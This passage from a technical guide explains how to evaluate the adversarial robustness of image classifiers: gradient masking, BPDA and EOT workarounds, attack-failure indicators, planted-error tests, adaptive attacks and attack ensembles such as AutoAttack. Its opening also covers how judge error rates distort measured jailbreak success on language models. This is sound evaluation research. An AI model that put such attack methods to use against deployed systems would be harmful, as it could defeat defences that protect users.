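In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of answers from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. The same can happen with two attacks on one system. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may provoke confused answers that judges wrongly count as harmful, which would inflate the scores of those attacks only.

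Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite from an earlier jailbreak study, the success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT-based judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

In the 60% and 46% example, the judge's overall accuracy was 80% for both systems, so reporting it would not have exposed the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack, and correcting the success rates when the error rates differ. Rearranging the formula gives α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 50% for both systems. Estimating TPR and FPR requires people to check a sample of answers from each attack against a written definition of success.

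## Checking that the best attack is strong enough

A pilot comparison finds only the best attack in the pool. More images or a better judge make the ranking more certain, but they cannot reveal errors that every attack missed. Attacks can easily miss the same errors for the same reason, as happened with defensive distillation, a training method that drives a classifier's output to extreme confidence. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 100 test images as 95% with the attack from the defence's original evaluation and 99% with APGD using cross-entropy. The classifier would have looked highly robust if the pool had held only these two attacks, but APGD with the DLR loss, which avoids the saturation of cross-entropy, reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

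Agreement between attacks is hard to interpret. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that, for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, running 17 attacks instead of one changed measured robustness by less than 1%. The most likely reason is that few errors remained to be found, but the results would look the same if all 17 attacks missed the same errors, so the evaluator needs evidence about the search itself.

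### How gradient masking hides errors

Attacks most often miss errors because of gradient masking, where a classifier still makes errors within ε but its gradients don't help an attack find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a proof, and seven relied on gradient masking. They traced the masking to three causes and found a way around each.

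One cause is a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.40, so the computed slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attack raise the 0.42 pixel to 0.451, which rounds to 0.467. The network's input then changes by 0.067, more than twice the budget.

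Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the rounding normally on the forward pass and treating it as if it did nothing on the backward pass. If g is the rounding step and f the rest of the classifier, the attack uses the gradient of f at the point g(x):

**∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)**

If the faulty step changes its input a lot, the attack needs a smooth function that imitates the step. This function should replace the step only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack became useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA often needs extra iterations because each gradient is slightly wrong.

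Randomness in a defence can also weaken an attack. If the defence randomly shifts or resizes the image before classifying it, each gradient describes only one random draw. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40%. An attack that uses one draw per step moves this pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. With 21 draws the direction is wrong about 17% of the time, and with 101 draws about 2%. However, 21 draws take 42 queries per step, so a limit of 2,000 queries allows only 47 steps.

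Very long computations also spoil gradients. Some defences clean up the image in a loop, feeding the output of each round into the next. If each of 200 rounds halves the gradient, the result is about 6×10⁻⁶¹ of its original size, which single precision rounds to zero. If each round doubles it, the gradient overflows. The attacker can avoid both problems by searching only among images that the loop, g, leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only such images, and adjusts z. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can skip the loop and take the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

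These techniques reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9% when tested without any adversarial training that their developers had added. The seventh, an MNIST defence, kept 55% accuracy. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 classifier that was adversarially trained with PGD and did not rely on gradient masking kept 47%.

### Signs that an attack is missing errors

An evaluator can often detect masking without knowing its cause, by finding a result that would be impossible if the attack searched well.

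The evaluator can run the best attack with a very large budget, as when checking an attack's code. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of its range. A deterministic classifier assigns the same class to this grey image every time, so on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is at most 10%. If accuracy under the best attack is 30%, the attack has missed errors on at least 20% of the images. The evaluator should then try a loss based on logits, larger steps, or a starting point that the classifier already misclassifies.

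Extra steps and restarts should eventually stop raising an attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate does not rise. If an attack succeeds on 40% of images in 100 steps, 46% in 200 and 51% in 400, its result still depends on when the evaluator stopped. The remedy is to keep increasing the steps or tune the step size until the success rate levels off. But a level success rate is weak evidence that the attack searched well, because an attack with a zero gradient also gets the same result at any number of steps.

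An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, because it has more information. Carlini and colleagues expect this to hold for individual images as well as on average, with very few images broken only by the gradient-free attack. The constructed pilot with attacks A, B and C would fail this test if A and B were versions of PGD and C used no gradients, because C alone broke 14 of the 200 images.

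For the same reason, a single large step should not beat many small ones. When it does, the small steps have probably become stuck near the original image, where masking is often worst, while the large step jumps past that region. A larger step size or a random start may help the iterative attack get past it too.

Transferred examples can also expose masking. The evaluator trains a similar classifier without the defence, attacks this substitute, and tests the resulting images on the defended classifier. An attacker with full access could do the same, so transferred examples should not succeed more often than a direct attack. If they do, the defended classifier has errors within ε that following its own gradients does not find. Carlini and colleagues advise using images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, since these are more likely to transfer. Pintor and colleagues note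 that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails on the substitute, so there is no adversarial example to transfer.

Finally, random sampling should find almost no errors that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. In an image with 3,072 colour values, a random change rarely causes an error, so if random sampling finds errors that PGD misses, PGD is searching very badly.

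### From a warning sign to a repair

When there is a sign that an attack is failing, the evaluator should keep every valid adversarial example, whichever attack found it, but should not assume that the attack that unexpectedly did best is strong enough. If Square Attack beats PGD, for example, the result shows that PGD is broken, and a repaired gradient attack may find far more errors than either.

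A few measurements on about ten images can narrow down the cause. A gradient of exactly zero, or an error message, suggests a non-differentiable step or a numerical problem. If the same image gives different gradients each time, the classifier is randomized. If neither happens, the evaluator can take a very small step and compare the change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. A large mismatch means the loss is too rough for the gradient to be useful. After repairing the attack, the evaluator should repeat the tests that failed.

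Passing all these tests does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues said their list of signs might not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues called their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that other researchers had nevertheless begun to treat five such signs as a sufficient test. Popovic and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the signs do not identify every case of masking.

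### Six automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into numerical rules that software can apply to a gradient attack while it runs:

| Problem | The indicator triggers when | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random draws |
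| Discarded success | The attack ends on an image that the classifier gets right, after passing through one that it gets wrong | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Failed transfer | The attack fools a substitute but not the real classifier | Attack the complete defence |
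| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

For example, if the loss is 2.0 at an image and differs from that by 0.3 on average at the nearby points, the relative variation is 15%, so the instability indicator triggers. If an attack improves its loss by 8 over the whole run and by 0.4 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the improvement, so the search is unfinished.

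The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator tests for missing gradients and unstable losses on a few images before running the attack, because either problem would spoil the whole run. After the run, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, unfinished searches and failed transfers. If these checks find no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget on a few images.

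Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, two versions of APGD and the attack repaired according to the indicators. For JPEG compression, the original attack and both versions of APGD used transferred examples:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
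| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the defences, the better version of APGD came within two percentage points of the repaired attack. On the other three, it left between 12% and 51% of images correctly classified, while the repaired attacks left 0% to 9%. Those three defences use random or non-differentiable operations, or make the loss very rough, and adjusting the step size automatically does not solve these problems. Some repairs were simple. For Ensemble Diversity, increasing PGD from the original evaluation's ten steps to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero.

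Pintor and colleagues chose these defences because earlier work had shown that the defences' evaluations were wrong, so the experiment does not show how well the indicators would detect an unfamiliar fault. They also ran PGD on an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one. No indicator triggered on either, and robust accuracy was 0% for the first and 48% for the second.

The stuck-search indicator is harder to interpret. It triggered on all six of the other robust classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, for two to ten of the ten images tried on each, and they concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. But an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search effectively within 8/255. Running 17 attacks on leading CIFAR-10 defences also had only a small effect, which suggests that large errors in such evaluations are uncommon. The six tests used APGD,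 while the adversarially trained control used PGD, so the choice of attack may explain part of the difference. If the indicator triggers, that is a good reason to try other losses, but not enough to reject a robust accuracy figure.

### Planting errors for the attack to find

A more direct check is to run the attack on a classifier that is known to have errors. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a classifier from the one under evaluation. They do this separately for each test image:

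1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all the points through every layer of the original network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner points and one for the edge points. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. Otherwise, a weakness caused by very large logits could disappear from the test.
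5. Attack the new classifier from the original image, using the same method as in the real evaluation.

Each edge point is within ε and belongs to the other class, so every image has at least one adversarial example. If the attack finds none, the failure is due to the attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

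A high score means little if the planted errors are easy to hit by chance, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If the attack scores 0.98 and random sampling scores 0.90, the test is too easy to reveal much about the attack. Adding inner points or moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge points makes the test harder, because either change leaves a smaller region of errors to find.

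The test can also be harder than the real task, so that even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it then clearly beats random sampling. It fails if it doesn't reach a near-perfect score on any version.

For one defence, an easy version of the test would have hidden the differences between three attacks. PGD left the defence's robust accuracy at 32.32%, APGD at 8.16% and FAB at 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by moving the boundary closer to the edge points, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

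The original attack failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences with flawed evaluations. Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before, and the test led to a successful attack on each. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values inside the network, in training mode, so the classifier behaved differently during the attack. Correcting this and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the test score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

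The other unbroken defence, by Yang and colleagues, includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The detector accepts all the planted errors in the regular version, while in the inverted version it rejects them all and the attack must find an error that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

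The original attack on this defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced its loss with one that rewarded both a wrong answer and internal features close to those of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations that passed show some of the test's limits. In one, the attack aimed away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not expose this fault because the planted classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

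An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the 13 improved attacks failed it, although each had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defence it targeted. Those defences may be even weaker than these attacks showed. The test also needs changes for classifiers whose last layer is not a simple weighted sum. Because the new classifier has only two classes, an attack that uses the DLR loss needs a different loss for the test, so the test does not check exactly the attack that the evaluator plans to use.

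### Attacks designed for one defence

If an attack fails these checks and the standard repairs don't help, the evaluator needs an adaptive attack, one redesigned for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show that an attack described as adaptive can still be too weak. They re-examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. The defences' developers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to that of a baseline model. They selected the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences would fail.

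A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They started with ordinary gradient steps on the complete defence and added something only when that failed. Complicated attacks are harder to fix because the evaluator cannot easily tell which part went wrong.

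Tramèr and colleagues also found loss functions that would have failed even with a perfect optimiser, because the highest loss did not correspond to a successful attack. For example, an attack on a defence with a detector might add the margin by which the classifier is wrong to the margin by which the image escapes detection. An image that the classifier gets wrong by 10 but the detector catches by 2 scores 10 − 2 = 8. An image that succeeds on both counts by 1 scores only 2, so maximising the sum favours the failed attack. Taking the smaller of the two margins gives −2 and 1 instead. This loss is positive exactly when the attack succeeds, so it is what they call a consistent loss.

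The k-winners-take-all defence, one of the 13, shows how a diagnosis can lead to a new loss. With k = 2, each layer keeps only its two largest values, so a layer with values 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5 outputs 3.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 2.2, the layer outputs 3.0, 0, 2.2 and 0. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this switch, because the third value has no effect on the output there.

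Such jumps can give the local slope the opposite sign from the overall trend. Suppose that, as part of an image gets brighter, the loss repeatedly falls by 0.5 over a distance of 0.1 and then jumps up by 1.5. The gradient between jumps is −5, so the attack darkens that part of the image. But brightening it raises the loss by 1 over each distance of 0.1, which is an average slope of +10.

The instability indicator triggered on all ten k-winners-take-all images that Pintor and colleagues checked. They therefore replaced the loss L with its average over random points around the current image:

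**L̃(x) = average of L(x + u), with u drawn from a normal distribution**

They used 2,000 points with a standard deviation of 8/255. Averaging smooths out the jumps and brings out the trend. The evaluator has to take care when computing the slope of L̃, however. In the example, every backward pass gives −5, so averaging the gradients would still give −5. An estimate from the loss values themselves includes the jumps:

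**∇L̃(x) ≈ average of (L(x + u) − L(x)) · u / σ²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of u. This is close to what a gradient-free attack does, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend such attacks when a loss is hard to differentiate. Pintor and colleagues also increased the number of steps and corrected the code to return the best image instead of the last one. Together, the changes reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. The unfinished-search and stuck-search indicators still triggered on some images, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

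The repaired attack would exceed the query limit of an ordinary pilot. If every step uses 2,000 random points, with a forward and a backward pass for each, one step takes 4,000 queries, twice AttackBench's limit for an entire run. Equal query limits are useful for ranking attacks, but the evaluator should lift them when testing whether the winner is strong enough. A few dozen images are enough for this test, because an adaptive attack that breaks many images the pilot's winner missed quickly shows that the winner was too weak.

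A defence combined with adversarial training needs the same scrutiny. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the classifier was trained on examples from a weak attack and never learned to resist strong attacks. An evaluator can check for this by also attacking an adversarially trained version without the extra defence.

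### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how these problems can combine in a classifier that does well on a standard set of attacks. It converts each image into four versions, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, adds random noise, shifts and small colour changes, and trains a network to classify all four versions together. It also makes a separate prediction from each of many layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected.

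A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value across predictors from all of that class's values. Each class's final score is the median across predictors or another high-ranking value, such as the third highest, so one badly fooled predictor can't determine the answer.

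Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their models, without adversarial training, reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the previous best. Attacks on the classifier also produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which they took as a sign of real robustness. They separately compared ways to combine ten networks, using only AutoAttack's first two attacks, both versions of APGD. Both attacks follow gradients, so this comparison could not show whether CrossMax's advantage came from gradient masking.

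The design gives good reason to suspect masking. Its random noise and shifts change the gradient from one run to the next. Taking the median also means that the gradient for each class comes from only one predictor. If five predictors give a class the values −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, the gradient comes from the one that gave −2. A small change to the image can put another predictor in the middle, so the attack keeps switching targets, much as it does with k-winners-take-all.

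Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and confirmed that its randomness and its way of combining predictions severely mask gradients. They used established adaptive techniques to reduce robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

These are corrected figures from February 2025. The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero because of a mistake in the attack code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255.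 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. An evaluator should recompute each change from the original image before counting any success, which would have exposed the mistake.

Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence, built on a larger network than the demonstration model Zhang and colleagues attacked. With changes correctly limited to 8/255, he reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the corrected 14%, because the two figures come from different models. Fort's figure is also an upper bound, which a better attack might lower. He concedes that the defence is vulnerable to adaptive attacks within the budget, so the remaining disagreement is about how robust it is.

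Fort also objects to what is counted as an error. In November 2024, he showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people agreed with the classifier, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a change within 8/255 alters what an image shows, counting the classifier's new answer as an error would underestimate its robustness. Two selected images and a restricted list of answers are not enough to establish how often this happens. To find out, an evaluator could ask people to label a random sample of successful attacks mixed with unchanged images, without telling them which are which.

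## Committing to one attack or to several

An evaluator whose best attack has passed these checks must still decide whether to run it alone or with others. Extra attacks never make the estimate worse, so the only argument for running fewer is the compute they take. Compute matters more when evaluators repeat the attack many times than when they run it once to support a published claim of robustness.

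### Work that repeats the attack

Adversarial training attacks every training image on each pass through the data. With 50,000 images, 100 passes and ten steps of PGD per image, the attack makes 100 million queries. A combination of attacks that used 4,000 queries per image on each pass would make 20 billion. Developers therefore train with one attack that needs few queries.

Committing to one attack carries the risk that the classifier learns to resist only that attack. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), warn that training with cross-entropy loss can make a classifier resist attacks that use the same loss, but not necessarily attacks that use other losses.

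Studies of many classifiers also tend to use one attack, which can rank the classifiers wrongly. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 defence with 71.40% robust accuracy and another with 61.74%. In the worst case over four attacks, the first had 36.45% and the second 59.53%. The single attack ranked them in the wrong order because it was much less effective against the first.

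For such a study, the evaluator should run the pilot on several of the classifiers and choose the attack that falls least far behind the best attack on its worst classifier. If attack D comes first by one point on nine of ten classifiers but trails attack E by 50 points on the tenth, E is the better choice, because D would make the tenth classifier look far too robust. The evaluator can then run further attacks on the classifiers that scored highest, since a failed attack could explain those scores.

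### How much several attacks add

In Croce and Hein's results, combining attacks added little once the best single attack for a classifier was known. They ran the same four attacks on 49 deterministic classifiers. On 41 of them, the worst case over all four was at most half a percentage point below the strongest attack's result, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. But an evaluator who used the same single attack on every classifier would have reported some results far above the worst case. The largest excess was almost 14 points for the most dependable attack and more than 60 points for each of the others.

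On these classifiers, combining attacks helped mainly by protecting against a wrong choice of attack. A pilot that reliably identified the strongest of the four would have given most of the same protection. But a pilot on 200 images can identify the wrong one, and attacks can complement each other more than these four did, as A and C do in the constructed pilot. A two-point difference also matters when a developer claims a one-point lead over an earlier defence. A final claim of robustness should therefore rest on several attacks.

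### AutoAttack as a fixed combination

The best-known combination is AutoAttack, which runs its four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings:

| Attack, in order | Runs on each image | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | One run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Nine runs of 100 iterations, one per target class | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | Nine runs of 100 iterations, one per target class | 2,700 |
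| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The figure for FAB is based on three passes per iteration, as in the implementations that Cinà and colleagues inspected. An image that survives all four attacks then requires about 9,700 queries.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, so an image that falls to the first attack needs no more than about 200 queries. The average number of queries per image therefore rises with the classifier's robustness. Scionis and colleagues measured 192 queries per image on a classifier whose robust accuracy under ℓ∞ fell to zero, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%.

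Running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to fool gives the same per-example worst case as running every attack on every image. The order of the attacks affects only the number of queries. In the constructed pilot, suppose attacks A and C each take 100 queries per image. If A runs first, 55% of the images go on to C, for an average of 155 queries per image. If C runs first, 70% go on to A, for an average of 170. Robust accuracy is 47% in either order.

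Running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break has two drawbacks. First, the later attacks are tested only on the harder images, so their success counts are a poor measure of their strength. A pilot should therefore run every attack on every image. Second, the shortcut works only at a single ε. Estimating the whole robustness curve requires running every attack on every image, because a later attack may find a smaller change that breaks an image an earlier one has already broken.

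Croce and Hein argue for fixed settings because they found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could end up with poor evaluations. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without fine-tuning for each new defence. With fixed settings, the result depends much less on the skill of the person running the test. A developer cannot make a defence look strong by choosing a bad step size, and results from different laboratories are easier to compare. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

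However, a fixed combination cannot adapt to a particular classifier. It will not replace a rounding step on the backward pass, or change its loss when a defence includes a detector. Developers who know the test in advance can also adjust a defence until it scores well, even without meaning to. The fixed settings also use the same amount of computation whether or not it helps. On the CIFAR-10 defence that kept 59.53% accuracy, targeted APGD alone gave 59.54%, so the other three attacks broke only one more image in 10,000, using about 7,900 queries for each surviving image. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues say the contributions of AutoAttack's separate parts have not been explored enough, and they test the parts one at a time.

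### Dividing a query limit between attacks

An evaluator can instead use measurements to set how much computation each attack gets. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) treat a combination as a list of attacks, each with a number of iterations. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most new images per iteration. It stops when no addition breaks another image or the total number of iterations would exceed a limit.

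This method is greedy, since it takes the best next step without planning ahead. It works reasonably well because attacks have diminishing returns. An attack that breaks 16 new images when added to A can break at most 16 new ones when added to A and B, since B may have already broken some of them. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that the greedy combination's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible with the same number of iterations. If the best combination broke 60% of the images, the greedy one might therefore break only 38%. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier and images used to choose the attacks.

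The practical results were much better than the guarantee. Liu and colleagues built one combination of attacks for ℓ∞ on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and another for ℓ2 on a single classifier, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences. In all but one case, the measured robust accuracy was at least as low as with AutoAttack and an earlier automatic method, and in 29 cases it was lower than any published figure.

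AutoAE works at a single ε, but Scionis and colleagues extended the greedy idea to the whole robustness curve. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD that shrinks ε after each success and enlarges it after each failure. It also includes runs aimed at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes and, for most of the attacks, five restarts. Every run lasts up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded the smallest change found after every ten, so they could calculate the result of any division of the queries without rerunning the attacks.

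The greedy procedure begins with no queries for any attack. At each step, it considers raising one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100 and computes:

**gain per added query = (new optimality − current optimality) / added queries**

Optimality here is the AttackBench score of the combination, averaged over the classifiers used for construction. The procedure makes the change with the largest gain, then recomputes all the gains. It stops when no change fits within the limit or none improves the score. Extending a run from 400 to 500 queries adds only 100 to the total, because the run can continue from where it stopped. AutoAE instead counts all the queries in the longer run.

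Scionis and colleagues recorded the combination at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones. For ℓ∞, the queries went to these attacks, counting restarts and targeted runs:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm APGD, DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Minimum-norm APGD, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
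| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Restarts took 8,700 of the 12,000 queries. Under ℓ2, DDN was in the pool but received no queries at any limit, presumably because the other attacks had already found changes about as small. Under ℓ0, FMN's main run received only 200 queries, which means it found some useful changes early, but running it longer would have helped less than restarting σ-zero.

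### Testing the allocation on other classifiers

A division of queries that suits some classifiers might fail on others. To check this, Scionis and colleagues randomly split 30 defended classifiers into groups of 17 and 13, with a similar mix of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in each. They built the combinations on the 17 and tested them on the other 13, using 1,000 images for each. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the groups, so the division of queries was not overfitted to the first 17.

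They also compared robust accuracy with AutoAttack's at the standard ε for each norm. At 12,000 queries, the results on the 13 held-out classifiers were:

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | AutoAttack's average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
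| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

The evidence is strongest for ℓ2, where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers even at 4,000 queries. AutoAttack used more than 4,000 on seven of them. The result for ℓ1 depends on extra computation. At 4,000 queries, already more than AutoAttack used on any of the 13 classifiers, the combination matched or beat it on only two.

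For ℓ∞, an evaluator who will report a single figure at the standard ε has little reason to replace AutoAttack. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new combinations, because Scionis and colleagues built them to do well over the whole curve. Their extra queries also produce that curve, while AutoAttack has to run again for each ε.

Building the combinations takes computation that doesn't count toward the query limit, because every attack must first run in full on every construction classifier. An evaluator can avoid this by starting from the published allocation. The pool contains no gradient-free attacks, so the evaluator should add one, such as Square Attack, if the classifier might mask its gradients.

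### The greedy rule on 200 images

The same rule works on a small pilot with a fixed ε, counting newly broken images instead of optimality. Suppose the evaluator has already chosen A in the constructed pilot, and the records show how many images each attack had broken after 50 and after 100 queries per image:

| Possible next step | Added queries per image | Newly broken images | Images per added query |
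|---|---|---|---|
| Run C for 50 queries | 50 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Run C for 100 queries | 100 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Run B for 100 queries | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |

The rule first picks C at 50 queries, although C at 100 breaks more images in total. Another 50 queries on C would break the other four images, a gain of 0.08 images per query. B can add at most 0.04 images per query, so the rule extends C to 100 queries. It picks B last, which adds two images for 100 queries.

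Two images out of 200 could easily be luck, so a small pilot cannot reliably distinguish late steps that differ only slightly. The greedy rule can also make poor use of a strict limit. Suppose the limit is 100 queries, one attack breaks 10 images in 10 queries, and another breaks 90 but needs all 100. The rule picks the first attack because it breaks more images per query, which leaves too few queries for the second. The evaluator should therefore check that the greedy combination breaks more images than any single attack given the whole limit.

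### Rejecting a weak classifier early

Each larger combination extends a smaller one, so an evaluator can start at 4,000 queries and continue only if the question is still open. The shortcut that Scionis and colleagues describe for rejecting a new classifier relies on this, and it works for whole robustness curves. If the new classifier's curve at 4,000 queries lies below the established one's curve at 12,000, further queries cannot raise it above the established one's on those images.

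In their example, the new classifier was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, and the established one against only ℓ∞ changes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new classifier kept 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, while the established one kept 66.7% after 12,000. The new classifier's accuracy was lower at every ε. Stopping its attack at 4,000 queries saved 8,000 queries per image, or 8 million over 1,000 images.

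If the curves cross, the evaluator can reject the new classifier only at the values of ε where its curve is lower. If its curve is higher, 4,000 queries are not enough to reach a conclusion, and the evaluator has to continue the run. Scionis and colleagues also suggest comparing the areas under the curves, but an area does not show at which values of ε a classifier is weak.

The rule doesn't help decide which attacks to drop based on a pilot. An attack that trails after 100 queries may lead after 1,000, because its curve also falls with more queries.

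### Letting a program search for the attack

Tuning how queries are divided among existing attacks does not help when all of them fail on a defence. Yao and colleagues automated part of an expert's work in designing an adaptive attack. Their program first tries removing layers of the classifier, or replacing them on the backward pass as in BPDA, and keeps the version on which APGD with cross-entropy loss works best. It uses this altered classifier only to generate changed images, which it then tests on the original.

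The program next builds a sequence of three attacks, each chosen for the images that the previous ones could not break. For each place in the sequence, it generates 64 candidates that differ in algorithm, loss and settings. It tests all of them on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images, and the best four of those on 400 images to find the winner. Choosing each attack this way takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 for running all 64 candidates on 10,000 images.

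An evaluator with many candidate attacks could run an ordinary pilot the same way. But the first round may eliminate a good attack by chance, because a result near 50% on 100 images has a margin of error of about ten points.

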